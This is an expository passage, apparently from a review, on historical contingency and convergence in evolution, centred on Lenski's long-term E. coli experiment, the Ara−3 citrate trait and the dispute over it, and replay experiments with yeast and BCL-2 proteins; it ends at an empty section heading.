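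Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, propose that the answer depends on how many features of a trait selection acts on at once. Their model concerns regulatory genes, which control the activity of other genes. Let *x* be the list of activity levels of these genes, *z* the list of features that selection favours, and *C* a table of how strongly each gene affects each feature. A lineage is perfectly adapted when

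*Cx* = *z*.

Suppose a trait depends on the activities of two genes. If selection requires only that the activities sum to 10, a lineage can use 5 and 5, 9 and 1, or any other pair with that sum. If a second feature requires the first activity to exceed the second by 2, the only solution is 6 and 4. Each added requirement leaves fewer ways to reach the trait, until only one remains.

The simulations followed 20 lineages with 50 regulatory genes each. Lineages that began with different patterns of gene activity generally ended up more alike when selection acted on more features. Those that began alike diverged most at intermediate complexity, because simple traits required little change and very complex ones required much the same changes in every lineage. Convergence weakened when the effects of the genes could also evolve.

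The model offers a new explanation for cases such as *Pax-6*, in which distant relatives build separately evolved organs using related genes. The usual explanation is that they inherited a simple forerunner of the organ. In the model, lineages come to use the genes in similar ways because few other ways would work. But every simulated lineage starts with the same 50 genes, with the same effects, so the model assumes much of the shared inheritance that Powell and Mariscal regard as possibly contingent. It shows that a common forerunner of the organ is unnecessary, but not that unrelated forms of life would arrive at the same genes.

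A study of wild fish found that differences between environments can affect convergence more than ancestry does. In *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes*, Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026) compared ten lineages that had independently colonised springs full of hydrogen sulfide, a gas that poisons most animals. The lineages span more than 40 million years of divergence. Across the 45 possible pairs of lineages, the number of genes whose activity in the gills had shifted convergently ranged from 0 to 412, out of 11,390.

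Pairs from more similar springs, as judged by water chemistry, temperature and climate, shared more of these shifts, but more closely related pairs did not. This departs from the trend that Blount and colleagues describe. Tobler and colleagues suggest that this is because even distant relatives had much the same machinery to modify. Hydrogen sulfide attacks an energy-producing system that nearly all animals share, and the pathway that breaks the gas down is also ancient. The result may not hold for traits that depend on newer genes, or even for other tissues in the same fish. The researchers sampled wild fish, so some of the shifts could be direct responses to the water rather than evolved differences, although experiments on one of the species suggest that such responses play a minor part.

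The study also weakens a common argument for contingency. Much of the variation among lineages followed differences between the springs. A simple comparison would count all these springs as the same environment, and the lineages that failed to converge would look like products of chance. We can't attribute a failure to converge to history without knowing how similar the conditions were. Whether evolution looks convergent also depends on the level of description. Three species that live in the same spring show very similar shifts in gene activity, but an earlier comparison of their genomes found little convergence in the DNA itself.

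### Innovations that arose once

Some of the most important steps in evolution seem to have happened only once. Orgogozo lists the genetic code, neurons and mitochondria (the structures that supply energy in complex cells). A single origin may mean that the step was very improbable, or that the first lineage to take it filled the available niches and left no room for another.

A third possibility is that other origins occurred and left no trace. Geerat Vermeij argued for this in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006), which compared 23 innovations that supposedly arose once with 55 that arose repeatedly. The supposedly unique ones were significantly older. This could be because early evolution was less repeatable or because the evidence of repeats has been lost. To see whether such losses were plausible, Vermeij looked at three innovations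 that molluscs evolved many times. Between 28 and 71 per cent of the origins, depending on the innovation, had produced groups of five species or fewer. Palaeontologists would be unlikely to detect groups that small from early in the history of life.

The effect can be large. Suppose that an innovation arises ten times, and that each origin has a 10 per cent chance of leaving descendants that biologists can find. The chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. The chance that none does is about 35 per cent. So when biologists find the innovation at all, they would see only one origin about 60 per cent of the time.

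Conway Morris adds that biologists tend to assume a single origin because it is the simplest explanation. He accepts that mitochondria probably arose once, when one cell took in another, but he notes that a similar event happened more than once. The chloroplasts of plants descend from a bacterium that lived inside another cell, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* separately took in a bacterium of the same broad group and now uses it in much the same way. These arguments make a single origin weak evidence that a step was improbable, but they do not show that the step was likely, and nobody has found a second case for most of these innovations.

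### Intelligence and the observer's own past

Human-level intelligence is another innovation with one known origin, and the evidence about it is also subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence is available only where someone exists to observe it. Anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve must already be intelligent, so they will find that it evolved on their own planet, however rare it is.

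Suppose intelligence evolves either on one suitable planet in ten or on one in a billion. If the universe has enough planets, observers exist in both cases, and all of them find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. This finding has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so by itself it cannot favour either. The same applies to every step our existence required, including the origin of complex cells if intelligence is impossible without them.

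Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) examined this selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, where they assessed the argument that engineers should be able to create human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it. Whether the effect undermines the argument depends partly on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers hold that we should give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, which would favour the view that intelligence evolves easily. If they are right, the selection effect does not undermine the argument. On the main alternative, it does so at least in part, and other evidence is needed.

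Convergent evolution can provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Any observer must have intelligent ancestors, but observers could exist on a planet without clever octopuses or crows. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only a simple nervous system. If sophisticated learning and problem-solving were extremely unlikely to evolve from such an animal, we would expect to find them only in our own lineage. Their presence in octopuses suggests that they were not so hard to evolve from that ancestor.

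The inference covers only the steps from the common ancestor of octopuses and humans to the abilities of a crow or an octopus. It gives no estimate for the earlier steps, which these lineages share, or for the later step to language and science. Conditions on Earth may also have been unusually favourable to intelligence, which would have helped every lineage at once.

Biologists seldom know how many lineages failed to evolve sabre teeth, and nobody can count the planets where intelligence never evolved. In a laboratory, an experimenter who starts a dozen identical populations can count both the populations that evolve a trait and those that don't.

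## Lenski's twelve populations of E. coli

On 24 February 1988, at the University of California, Irvine, the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in separate flasks. All twelve came from the same strain and grew on the same food in the same conditions, and he wanted to know whether they would evolve in the same way. This design is a parallel replay experiment, in which identical populations evolve side by side, so any differences that appear are due to chance. In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski recalls that he planned to stop at 2,000 generations, which took about ten months. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment, or LTEE, has now run for more than 82,500 generations.

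### How the experiment works

Each flask holds 10 millilitres of liquid with a small amount of glucose, 25 micrograms per millilitre. The bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out. Every day a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh liquid, leaving 99 per cent of the bacteria behind. Each population then grows back a hundredfold, from around 5 million cells to around 500 million. This takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, so a day is about 6.6 generations.

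The researchers freeze a sample of each population at −80 °C every 500 generations (75 days). The bacteria survive freezing, so the researchers can revive an ancestor and grow it alongside its descendants, or restart evolution from an earlier point.

Lenski founded each population from a separate single cell. The strain has no known way of passing genes between cells, so all variation comes from new mutations, which arise independently in each population. Most selection experiments with animals such as fruit flies instead begin with a genetically varied population. Lenski notes that this makes repeatable outcomes more likely, because selection can favour variants that all the replicates had at the start.

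The founding cells differed by design in one trait, the ability to grow on the sugar arabinose. This difference has no effect on fitness in the LTEE, but it makes colonies turn red or white on a test plate, so researchers can count two competitors from the same flask. The populations' names, such as Ara−3 and Ara+1, also come from this difference.

The experiment moved with Lenski to Michigan State University in the early 1990s and went to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin in 2022. Barrick has since joined Michigan State and brought it back. According to the LTEE's *Return of the coli*, his team restarted the populations there on 10 September 2025 at 82,000 generations and froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. If nothing has interrupted the daily transfers, the populations will have reached about 85,000 generations by December 2026. Some are behind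 the others because contamination forced researchers to restart them from earlier frozen samples. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* put Ara−3 about 2,500 generations behind.

### The fitness curve

Lenski's group measures fitness by competition. Researchers mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor, let them grow together, and count both types before and after. If the evolved bacteria multiply by a factor *E* and the ancestor by a factor *A*, the relative fitness of the evolved bacteria is

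*w* = ln *E* / ln *A*.

Suppose the two types start the day in equal numbers, and the evolved bacteria multiply 179-fold while the ancestor multiplies 21-fold. Then *w* = ln 179 / ln 21 ≈ 1.7, so the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times for each doubling of the ancestor.

All twelve populations became much fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly. A slowing curve might be approaching a ceiling, or it might keep rising forever by smaller and smaller amounts. Michael Wiser and colleagues compared these possibilities in 2013, using samples from the first 50,000 generations. With *t* as the number of generations, their best-fitting curve with a ceiling was

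*w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* / (*t* + 4431),

which can never exceed 1.7007. Their best-fitting curve without one was a power law,

*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950.

The power law fitted better than the curve with a ceiling. It rises steeply and then very gradually. Half of the gain it gives for the first 50,000 generations comes in roughly the first 4,300. Much later, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by only about 1.24. Wiser and colleagues also fitted both curves to the early data alone, such as the first 20,000 generations, and used them to predict the rest. The power law predicted the later measurements accurately, while the curve with a ceiling consistently underestimated them.

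Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested the curves on 10,000 further generations in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). The expected changes were small, so they ran more than 1,100 competitions. They used nine of the populations, because the standard test no longer worked on the other three. All nine had higher average fitness at 50,000 generations than at 40,000, and higher again at 60,000.

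| Generations | Measured gain | Power law | Curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

Over the whole period, the bacteria gained somewhat more fitness than the power law predicted, whereas a ceiling would have led them to gain less.

A simple model described in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* produces a power law from clonal interference and diminishing returns. Clonal interference occurs because bacteria in the LTEE do not exchange genes. When two beneficial mutations arise in different cells, the cells' descendants compete, and usually only one lineage can take over. Diminishing returns is a form of epistasis in which a beneficial mutation helps less if the bacterium is already fit. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations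 through long-term bacterial evolution*, found direct evidence that opportunities for improvement shrink. They measured the effect of inserting DNA into each gene in bacteria from different points in the first 50,000 generations. The proportion of harmful insertions changed little over time, but the supply of beneficial ones fell sharply.

The fitness curve is the experiment's most repeatable result, and it describes the outcome at the broadest level, as a single number. That number depends on how fitness is measured. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, point out that the LTEE reports fitness per generation of the competitor, while some other laboratories report it per growth cycle. The two measures can rank the same mutants differently because a mutant can affect how much its competitor grows.

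### Same genes, different mutations

The populations also changed physically in similar ways. Their cells became larger, grew faster on glucose, and began growing almost immediately after each transfer, whereas the ancestor took about an hour. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) adds that all the populations evolved small changes in how their DNA is coiled.

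Blount and colleagues report that the beneficial mutations behind these traits accumulated in many of the same genes across some or all of the populations, but were rarely identical. In some genes, one population had an inserted piece of DNA and others had changes to single DNA letters. Insertions usually disrupt a gene, so Lenski and colleagues infer that losing some or all of the gene's function was beneficial, and researchers have confirmed this in some cases. There are far more ways to weaken a gene than to make one precise improvement to it, so different mutations can readily weaken the same gene in different populations.

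Repeated changes to the same gene are also evidence of selection, since random mutations would seldom hit the same gene in many populations. *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (2016) analysed 264 complete genomes from the twelve populations. The data from populations that kept the ancestor's mutation rate fitted a model in which most mutations that took over a population were beneficial. The share of beneficial mutations fell as fitness rose, while mutations with no effect on fitness built up at a constant rate.

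Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from whole populations every 500 generations. This shows mutations rising and falling in frequency, as well as those that eventually take over the population. *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors* notes that genetic change in these data was rapid and nearly steady, even though fitness gains slowed. Two populations with almost the same fitness curve can therefore keep diverging genetically.

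### How the populations diverged

Six of the twelve populations evolved defects in DNA repair that made them mutate much faster. Researchers measured three of these and found that the rate of single-letter mutations had risen about a hundredfold. A higher mutation rate produces more harmful mutations, but also more beneficial ones for selection to act on. These three were the fittest of the nine populations in the 2015 study at all three dates. If mutation rate made no difference, the chance of those three ranking highest at any one date would be 3/9 × 2/8 × 1/7, or about 1.2 per cent.

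Most populations also split into lineages that coexisted for long periods. This surprised Lenski, who had designed the experiment to discourage it. Two types can coexist when each does better while rare, for instance because one feeds on the other's waste. Lenski chose a single food at a low concentration so that little waste would build up. But researchers reported in 2000 that two lineages had evolved and persisted within one flask, and later sequencing found more cases. N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues put the share of LTEE populations with semi-stable coexistence at 75 per cent in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026). They add that neither coexisting lineages nor raised mutation rates, both common in the LTEE, have appeared in laboratory evolution experiments with budding yeast in standard media. Thousands of generations in a flask therefore do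 not always produce these outcomes.

Fitness itself differed a little. Between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, its standard deviation among the nine populations was about 5 per cent after allowing for measurement error. When Lenski and colleagues left out the three fast-mutating populations and an unusual one called Ara+1, the standard deviation among the remaining five was still between 1 and 2 per cent, more than measurement error could explain.

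Ara+1 had the lowest fitness of the nine, so diminishing returns should have given it the most room to improve, but it improved least. Lenski and colleagues conclude that it had reached a region of the fitness landscape with few beneficial mutations within reach. They suspect the cause was a mobile piece of DNA that was unusually active in this population and kept inserting copies of itself into the genome. Some insertions may have been beneficial overall but disrupted a gene more than was ideal, and the excess may have been hard for later mutations to correct. They describe this explanation as conjecture.

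As in other evolution experiments, the populations differ more in fitness when researchers test them in a new environment. Selection in every flask favored fast growth on glucose, but not growth on other foods, so mutations with the same benefit in the LTEE could have quite different effects in other environments. Many populations have lost the ability to grow on substances they no longer encounter. Blount and colleagues also describe an experiment that moved bacteria from the populations to maltose, another sugar, and further evolution there soon reduced the differences.

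All these differences began with chance mutations, which then affected what each population could evolve next. For the first 30,000 generations the effects were subtle, and all twelve flasks looked much the same.

### One population grows on citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. When Lenski once tried leaving it out, the cells grew well on some days and failed to grow on others. *E. coli* normally cannot use citrate as food when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability as one of the defining features of the species. When the experiment began, Lenski wondered whether his bacteria would evolve the ability. He thought it might be either impossible or so easy that every population would soon do it.

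In January 2003 Tim Cooper, a researcher in the laboratory, was doing the daily transfers when he saw that one flask was much cloudier than the other eleven. It held the population Ara−3, in which some bacteria were growing on citrate. The first bacteria able to do this had appeared after about 31,000 generations, but they grew poorly on citrate and remained uncommon. By about 33,000 generations, when Cooper noticed the cloudiness, they had improved enough to increase the number of cells in the flask several-fold. The benefit was large because the flasks contain much more citrate than glucose and no other bacteria were using the citrate. Yet no other population had evolved the trait by 75,000 generations.

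Blount and colleagues describe two possible explanations. The trait might have needed one extraordinarily rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time and happened to occur in this one. Or it might have needed earlier mutations that Ara−3 had acquired and the others had not. Biologists call these potentiating mutations, because they make a later trait possible or more likely. Selection could not have favoured them for their role in growth on citrate, because that ability did not yet exist, so they must have spread by luck or because they were useful in some other way.

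Both explanations predict that the trait will be rare, so the twelve flasks alone cannot distinguish them, but they predict different results if evolution restarts from bacteria of different dates. If the trait needed only a rare mutation, an early ancestor should be as likely to produce it as a late one, but if it needed potentiating mutations, bacteria from after those mutations should produce it more often.

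### Restarting evolution from frozen samples

Zachary Blount, then a graduate student, used the frozen samples to find out. In an analytic replay experiment, he and his colleagues took clones from 16 points in Ara−3's history, none of which could grow on citrate, and let them evolve again.

Blount, Borland and Lenski published the results in 2008. In one experiment, they kept 72 populations under the same conditions as the LTEE, and citrate growth evolved four times. In two others, they put bacteria from 340 and then 2,800 cultures on plates where citrate was the main food available, and found five and eight independent cases. In total, the trait reappeared 17 times in 3,212 replays, always in bacteria descended from clones taken at generation 20,000 or later. Across all their tests, they found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones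 taken from the first 15,000 generations.

One LTEE population produces about 500 million new cells a day, or about 2.5 trillion over the 5,000 days that 33,000 generations take. Blount and colleagues therefore examined about seven times as many early cells in their search as Ara−3 produced before it turned cloudy, and found nothing.

The replays support potentiation and suggest that at least one potentiating mutation had arisen by 20,000 generations. Even with potentiation, the trait was far from inevitable. Most replays from late clones failed to evolve it, even though the original population was by then within a few thousand generations of evolving it. The trait was contingent on the population's history, and whether it appeared in any given run still depended on chance.

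### Potentiating, enabling and refining mutations

Later genetic work divided the evolution of the trait into stages. The mutation that first allowed growth on citrate involved *citT*, a gene for a transporter protein that moves citrate into the cell. The ancestor already had this gene but kept it switched off when oxygen was present. In Ara−3, a stretch of DNA containing *citT* was duplicated, and the new copy landed beside a promoter, a sequence that switches on nearby genes. This promoter was active in oxygen, so the cells could now make the existing transporter when oxygen was present.

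This gave the bacteria only a weak ability to use citrate, because the transporter works by exchange. For each citrate molecule it brings in, it pushes out a smaller molecule such as succinate. Citrate has six carbon atoms and succinate has four, so the cell gains only two. A refining mutation switched on another gene, *dctA*, whose transporter brings succinate back into the cell. Such mutations made the trait highly beneficial, and the flask turned cloudy.

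The potentiating mutations are harder to identify, because an earlier mutation could have either raised the rate at which citrate users arose or improved their chances of surviving. In the 2008 experiments, late clones produced citrate users at a higher rate, although their overall mutation rate had not risen. In 2018, Leon and colleagues studied survival, and their results suggest that Ara−3 approached the trait less steadily than it had seemed.

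They found that the ability to grow on citrate was slightly beneficial in the original ancestor. But in the early generations, mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose were spreading one after another, and a rare citrate user with a small advantage could not compete. Suppose that in the time the ancestor doubles 100 times, a citrate user doubles 101 times and a glucose mutant doubles 110 times. If they start in equal numbers, the glucose mutants end up 2⁹ = 512 times as common. The daily transfers, which discard 99 per cent of the cells, would probably eliminate the citrate users soon afterwards.

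Adaptation to glucose then produced bacteria in which the ability to use citrate was harmful. Between 10,000 and 29,000 generations, Ara−3 acquired further mutations, some of which seem to have helped it grow on acetate, a waste product of glucose metabolism. In these bacteria, using citrate was slightly beneficial again. By this time, mutations with large benefits had also stopped sweeping through the population, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to acquire mutations that improved their use of citrate.

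Timing therefore mattered as well as genes. The same ability would have been slightly useful at first, harmful later and slightly useful again after that, and it had time to improve only in the last period. The other populations also went through fierce competition early on, and their fitness gains slowed in much the same way, so weaker competition alone cannot explain why only Ara−3 succeeded. Its particular mutations and luck must also have mattered.

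### The dispute over direct selection

In 1982 the geneticist Barry Hall obtained citrate-using *E. coli* in the laboratory in about two weeks. Scott Minnich, Carolyn Hovde and Dustin Van Hofwegen, of the University of Idaho, wanted to know why the same change had taken 15 years in the LTEE. In 2016 they reported selecting directly for the trait by growing *E. coli* in liquid where citrate was the main or only food. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, from both strain B, which Lenski uses, and K-12, the other standard laboratory strain. The trait appeared in as few as 12 generations and the refined version within 100. The mutations were of the same kind as in Ara−3, with extra copies of the *citT* gene followed by a rearrangement that put it beside an active promoter. Bacteria without *citT* never evolved the trait.

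They concluded that the trait was rare in the LTEE because of the experiment's conditions. Minnich and Hovde (2025) explain how in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. Extra copies of a gene are among the most common mutations in bacteria, but cells also lose them easily. Extra copies of *citT* help a cell when the glucose has run out and only citrate remains, but may be a burden while glucose is plentiful. When the flask gets fresh glucose every day, selection for the extra copies keeps reversing before the next mutation can make the change permanent. When the Idaho group used a procedure like Lenski's but transferred the bacteria weekly, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers.

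Lenski and others replied that experiments under these conditions do not show how the trait evolved in the LTEE. Minnich and Hovde disagree, because strong and weak selection led to the same kinds of mutation. This is good evidence about the mechanism and a striking case of repeatability. It is weaker evidence about timing, because two procedures can lead to the same change without being equally likely to reach it or equally affected by history.

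Minnich and Hovde also estimate that the change to *citT* occurs in about 1 cell in 10⁵, and the mutation that switches on *dctA* in about 1 in 10⁹ or 10¹⁰. They put the chance of both at about 1 in 10¹⁴. Since some 10¹⁴ cells were produced in 33,000 generations, by their estimate about one success would be expected without any potentiation.

The estimate of the number of cells looks too high. Lenski's figures for the flasks imply about 2.5 × 10¹² cells per population, or 3 × 10¹³ for all twelve. The expected number of successes would then be about 0.3, which still leaves roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one success. Multiplying the two mutation rates also assumes that a cell must acquire both mutations at once. If the first gives even a slight advantage, its carriers can multiply, and the second becomes much more likely to occur in one of them. The calculation therefore cannot rule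 out bad luck in the other eleven flasks. But it treats a cell from generation 5,000 the same as one from generation 30,000, so it doesn't explain why the trait reappeared only in descendants of the later clones in the replays, which remain the best evidence for potentiation.

Finally, Minnich and Hovde argue that the choice of strain mattered. K-12 switches on *dctA* by itself when succinate is present. Strain B cannot, because it lacks five DNA letters in a gene for sensing succinate, so it needs an extra mutation to make full use of citrate. They think that if Lenski had started with K-12, all twelve flasks would probably have evolved the trait quickly. Their experiments with K-12 used direct selection or weekly transfers, so the prediction for daily transfers is an extrapolation. If it is correct, the outcome was contingent on a small deletion that strain B happened to have when the experiment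 began, rather than on rare mutations during the experiment.

The two groups agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. The Idaho results show that *E. coli* does not need thousands of generations of preparation to grow on citrate. The replays show that under the LTEE's conditions, the history of Ara−3 affected its chances of evolving that ability. Leon and colleagues' work explains how both can be true. A cell that can use even a little citrate has few rivals where citrate is the main food, but where cells also compete for glucose, it may lose to a better glucose user before its descendants get better at using citrate.

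An outcome can therefore be contingent under one selection regime and routine under another, so a description of citrate growth as contingent is incomplete unless it mentions the daily transfers and scarce glucose. Similarly, a description of a behaviour as contingent because it appears in only one of several trained networks is incomplete without the training objective, since the behaviour might appear in every run if the objective rewarded it directly. However, a single network has no rival lineages, so competition between lineages could not explain why the behaviour failed to appear in the other runs.

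### When the less fit lineage wins

Researchers replayed Ara−3 to find out when an outcome became likely. In 2011 Woods and colleagues used the same method to find out why one lineage had beaten another in a different LTEE population. They took four closely related clones from an early stage of that population. Some belonged to the lineage that later took over the population, and the others to one that died out. Surprisingly, the eventual winners were less fit than the eventual losers at that early stage.

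Woods and colleagues tested whether the eventual winners had just been lucky, since a less fit lineage may happen to get a very good mutation first. They restarted evolution repeatedly from each clone and found that the eventual winners were more evolvable, meaning more likely to produce beneficial mutations with large effects. Using genome sequencing and genetic manipulation, they traced the difference to a strong interaction between mutations at two places in the genome. The losing lineage's early advantage came from a mutation that reduced the benefit of a later one.

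Natural selection cannot favour a lineage for its future potential, so the eventual winners prevailed only because they survived long enough to realise theirs. A biologist who measured fitness at the early date would have predicted the wrong winner, but the results of the replays would have given good reason to predict the right one. The opposite may have happened in Ara+1, where the lineage with poor prospects seems to have taken over the whole population.

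What a population can evolve may also depend on the other organisms around it. Meyer and colleagues ran replays with a virus called phage lambda, which infects *E. coli* by attaching to a particular molecule on the cell's surface. Some of the viruses evolved to attach to a different molecule. Blount and colleagues recount that this depended on mutations that had first arisen in the bacteria, as well as on the virus's own genes.

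One set of replays in the LTEE failed to reproduce the original event. After citrate users took over Ara−3, a minority of bacteria that could not use citrate survived beside them for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. Lenski's group restarted 20 populations from each of two dates before the extinction, and the minority survived in all 40. The extinction may have been rare bad luck. But Lenski also mentions that the cause could have been a mistake in preparing the liquid, soap left in a flask, or the quality of the water, the one ingredient his laboratory cannot fully control. In that case, the replays did not repeat the original conditions, under which the extinction might have happened every time.

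## How different starting points change what evolves

Lenski's twelve populations began as copies of one strain, so they show how far identical populations diverge, but not whether populations that already differ would become alike under the same conditions. Biologists test that with historical difference experiments. In the first phase, populations acquire different histories, either in the laboratory or in the wild. In the second, they all evolve in the same environment.

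### Twelve histories and a new food

In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind designed to measure the effect of history. They took a clone from each of the twelve LTEE populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone. The 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations in the same liquid, with maltose in place of glucose. With three populations per clone, the researchers could separate the effects of history from those of chance.

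As Blount and colleagues recount, the clones' fitness varied greatly when they first grew on maltose, and then converged rapidly as they evolved there.

Cell size did not converge as much. It was only weakly correlated with fitness, and Travisano and colleagues found that history and chance influenced it more strongly. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena, 2013) describes this as a general tendency in such experiments, with history affecting traits that determine fitness less than traits that hardly affect it. Selection can only remove differences that affect reproduction, so if large and small cells grow equally well on maltose, a population can keep whichever size it inherited.

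### Why less fit strains catch up

A much larger experiment on yeast shows how fitness can converge. In *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast*, Jerison, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2017) crossed a laboratory strain with a wine strain and chose 230 of the offspring as founders. The parents differ at about 50,000 places in the genome, so two founders differ at about 25,000 on average. The researchers started eight populations from each founder, four in a rich medium at 30 °C and four in a poorer one at 37 °C, and let all 1,840 populations evolve for 500 generations.

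The founder's identity accounted for 61 per cent of the variance in fitness gains at 30 °C and 65 per cent at 37 °C. The rest came from chance and measurement error. Most of the founder's influence came through its initial fitness, which alone explained 42 per cent of the variance at 30 °C and 52 per cent at 37 °C, with less fit founders gaining more.

This rule is enough to shrink the initial differences. Suppose that a founder with fitness *X* gains *a* − *bX* on average, where *a* and *b* are constants. Its descendants then have an average fitness of

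*X* + (*a* − *bX*) = *a* + (1 − *b*)*X*.

If *b* is 0.7, two founders whose fitness differed by 10 percentage points will have descendants whose fitness differs by only 3 points. Blount and colleagues describe the yeast result as a strong tendency for later adaptation to erase earlier history.

One explanation, the global epistasis hypothesis, is that the benefit of a mutation depends on how fit its carrier already is, not on which genes make it so. A biologist could then predict how quickly a population would adapt by knowing only its fitness. The alternative is idiosyncratic epistasis, in which the benefit depends on the particular genes present. The yeast showed some of both. Initial fitness explained 70 to 80 per cent of the founders' influence, but one region of the genome strongly affected which genetic changes came later. All the founders were mixtures of the same two parental genomes,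 so it is unclear whether more distant relatives would catch up in the same way.

### The same function from different mutations

Xie and colleagues compared protein function and sequence, which are more detailed outcomes than fitness. They studied the BCL-2 family of proteins, which bind to partner proteins to help control whether an animal cell destroys itself. Human MCL-1 binds the partners BID and NOXA, whereas human BCL-2 binds only BID. The researchers inferred the sequences of extinct family members from those of present-day members, made the proteins, and tested them. The common ancestor of MCL-1 and BCL-2 bound both partners, and the BCL-2 branch lost its ability to bind NOXA early in animal evolution.

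Xie and colleagues began with six proteins, two human and four ancestral. Three bound both BID and NOXA, and they selected these to stop binding NOXA but keep binding BID. The other three bound only BID, and they selected these to bind NOXA as well. They put the gene for each protein into a virus that infects bacteria, and engineered the bacteria so that the virus could produce infectious offspring only if its protein bound the right partner. Each protein went through four separate runs of four days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication.

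All 24 runs produced the target function, but rarely through the same mutations. Xie and colleagues counted 100 mutant states, meaning a new amino acid at a particular position, that became reasonably common in at least one run. Of these, 73 appeared in only one run. Two runs from the same protein differed, on average, in 78 per cent of the states they acquired, compared with 92 per cent for two runs from different proteins under the same selection.

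These figures probably overstate how unpredictable the functional changes were, because some mutations may have become common without contributing to the new function. One mutation arose in every run that selected for binding BID alone, yet it had no detectable effect on binding. Also, every site that mutated in more than one run either touches the partner protein or lies in a structural element that does. The runs were therefore more alike in where the protein changed than in which mutations arose.

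The effect of the starting point, or contingency, grew steadily with evolutionary distance, while the effect of chance stayed about the same. Xie and colleagues measured genetic variance as the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a site differ. Chance raised this variance by an average of 30 per cent, and different starting points raised it by a further 80 per cent. At the distance that separates the two human proteins, contingency roughly doubled the variance, and its effect was three times as large as that of chance. The most distant pair of proteins selected to lose NOXA binding acquired 34 mutant states between them, three of which arose from both. The most distant pair selected to gain it shared one state out of 40.

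A further test showed why. For each starting protein, the researchers identified a set of mutations sufficient to give it the new function. They then put each set into the other proteins that had undergone the same selection. In 11 of 12 cases, the transplanted mutations either had no useful effect or damaged the protein's ability to bind BID. The one success was between the two most similar proteins, and the reverse swap failed.

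### How epistasis makes outcomes contingent

The transplants failed because of epistasis. Suppose a mutation changes fitness by *s* in one genetic background and by *s* + *ε* in another, where *ε* measures the interaction with the genes that differ. If *s* is 0.02 and *ε* is 0.01, the mutation is beneficial in both backgrounds but spreads faster in the second. If *s* is −0.02 and *ε* is 0.05, the mutation is harmful in the first background and beneficial in the second, a reversal called sign epistasis. Sign epistasis matters most for contingency because selection will remove the mutation from one population and spread it through another, even though both live in the same environment.

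A permissive change makes a later mutation acceptable or useful, and a restrictive change makes it harmful. The potentiating mutations that led to growth on citrate in the LTEE had much the same effect as permissive changes. In the BCL-2 family, Xie and colleagues found that both kinds of change had occurred on almost every branch of the family tree, including branches on which the proteins' binding had stayed the same. The mutations a protein can accept later can therefore change even while its function stays the same.

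Epistasis can also amplify chance within a single set of replicates. When human MCL-1 evolved to stop binding NOXA, one mutation appeared in all four runs. It stopped the binding only when combined with other mutations. Several different sets of these worked, and chance determined which set each run acquired.

Yet epistasis can also make evolution more repeatable. In the antibiotic-resistance experiment reported in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues, 2006), epistasis left only 18 of the 120 direct routes open. A few interactions could close so many routes because, if one mutation helps only after a second is present, half of the 120 orders fail. Four of the five mutations failed to increase resistance in some combinations. Many of the 18 open routes were also very unlikely, and the Harvard Gazette (2006) put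 the number that gave a meaningful advantage at about ten. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that protein evolution might be largely reproducible and even predictable.

Weinreich and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of what Xie and colleagues found because the two experiments held different things fixed. Weinreich and colleagues fixed the starting gene, the end point and the five mutations separating them, and asked which routes led from one to the other. Interactions among the mutations ruled out most routes, so repeated runs to that end point would tend to use the same few. Xie and colleagues fixed only the function. Many sequences could provide it, and interactions among mutations determined which of those sequences each starting protein could reach.

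The count of 18 also depends on which mutations and paths the researchers considered. Wu and colleagues point out that early studies of this kind considered only two amino acids at each site, and that most of this work looked at direct paths, in which every step brings the protein closer to the final sequence. A real population might get around a blocked step by acquiring a beneficial mutation and later losing it.

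### How long a prediction lasts

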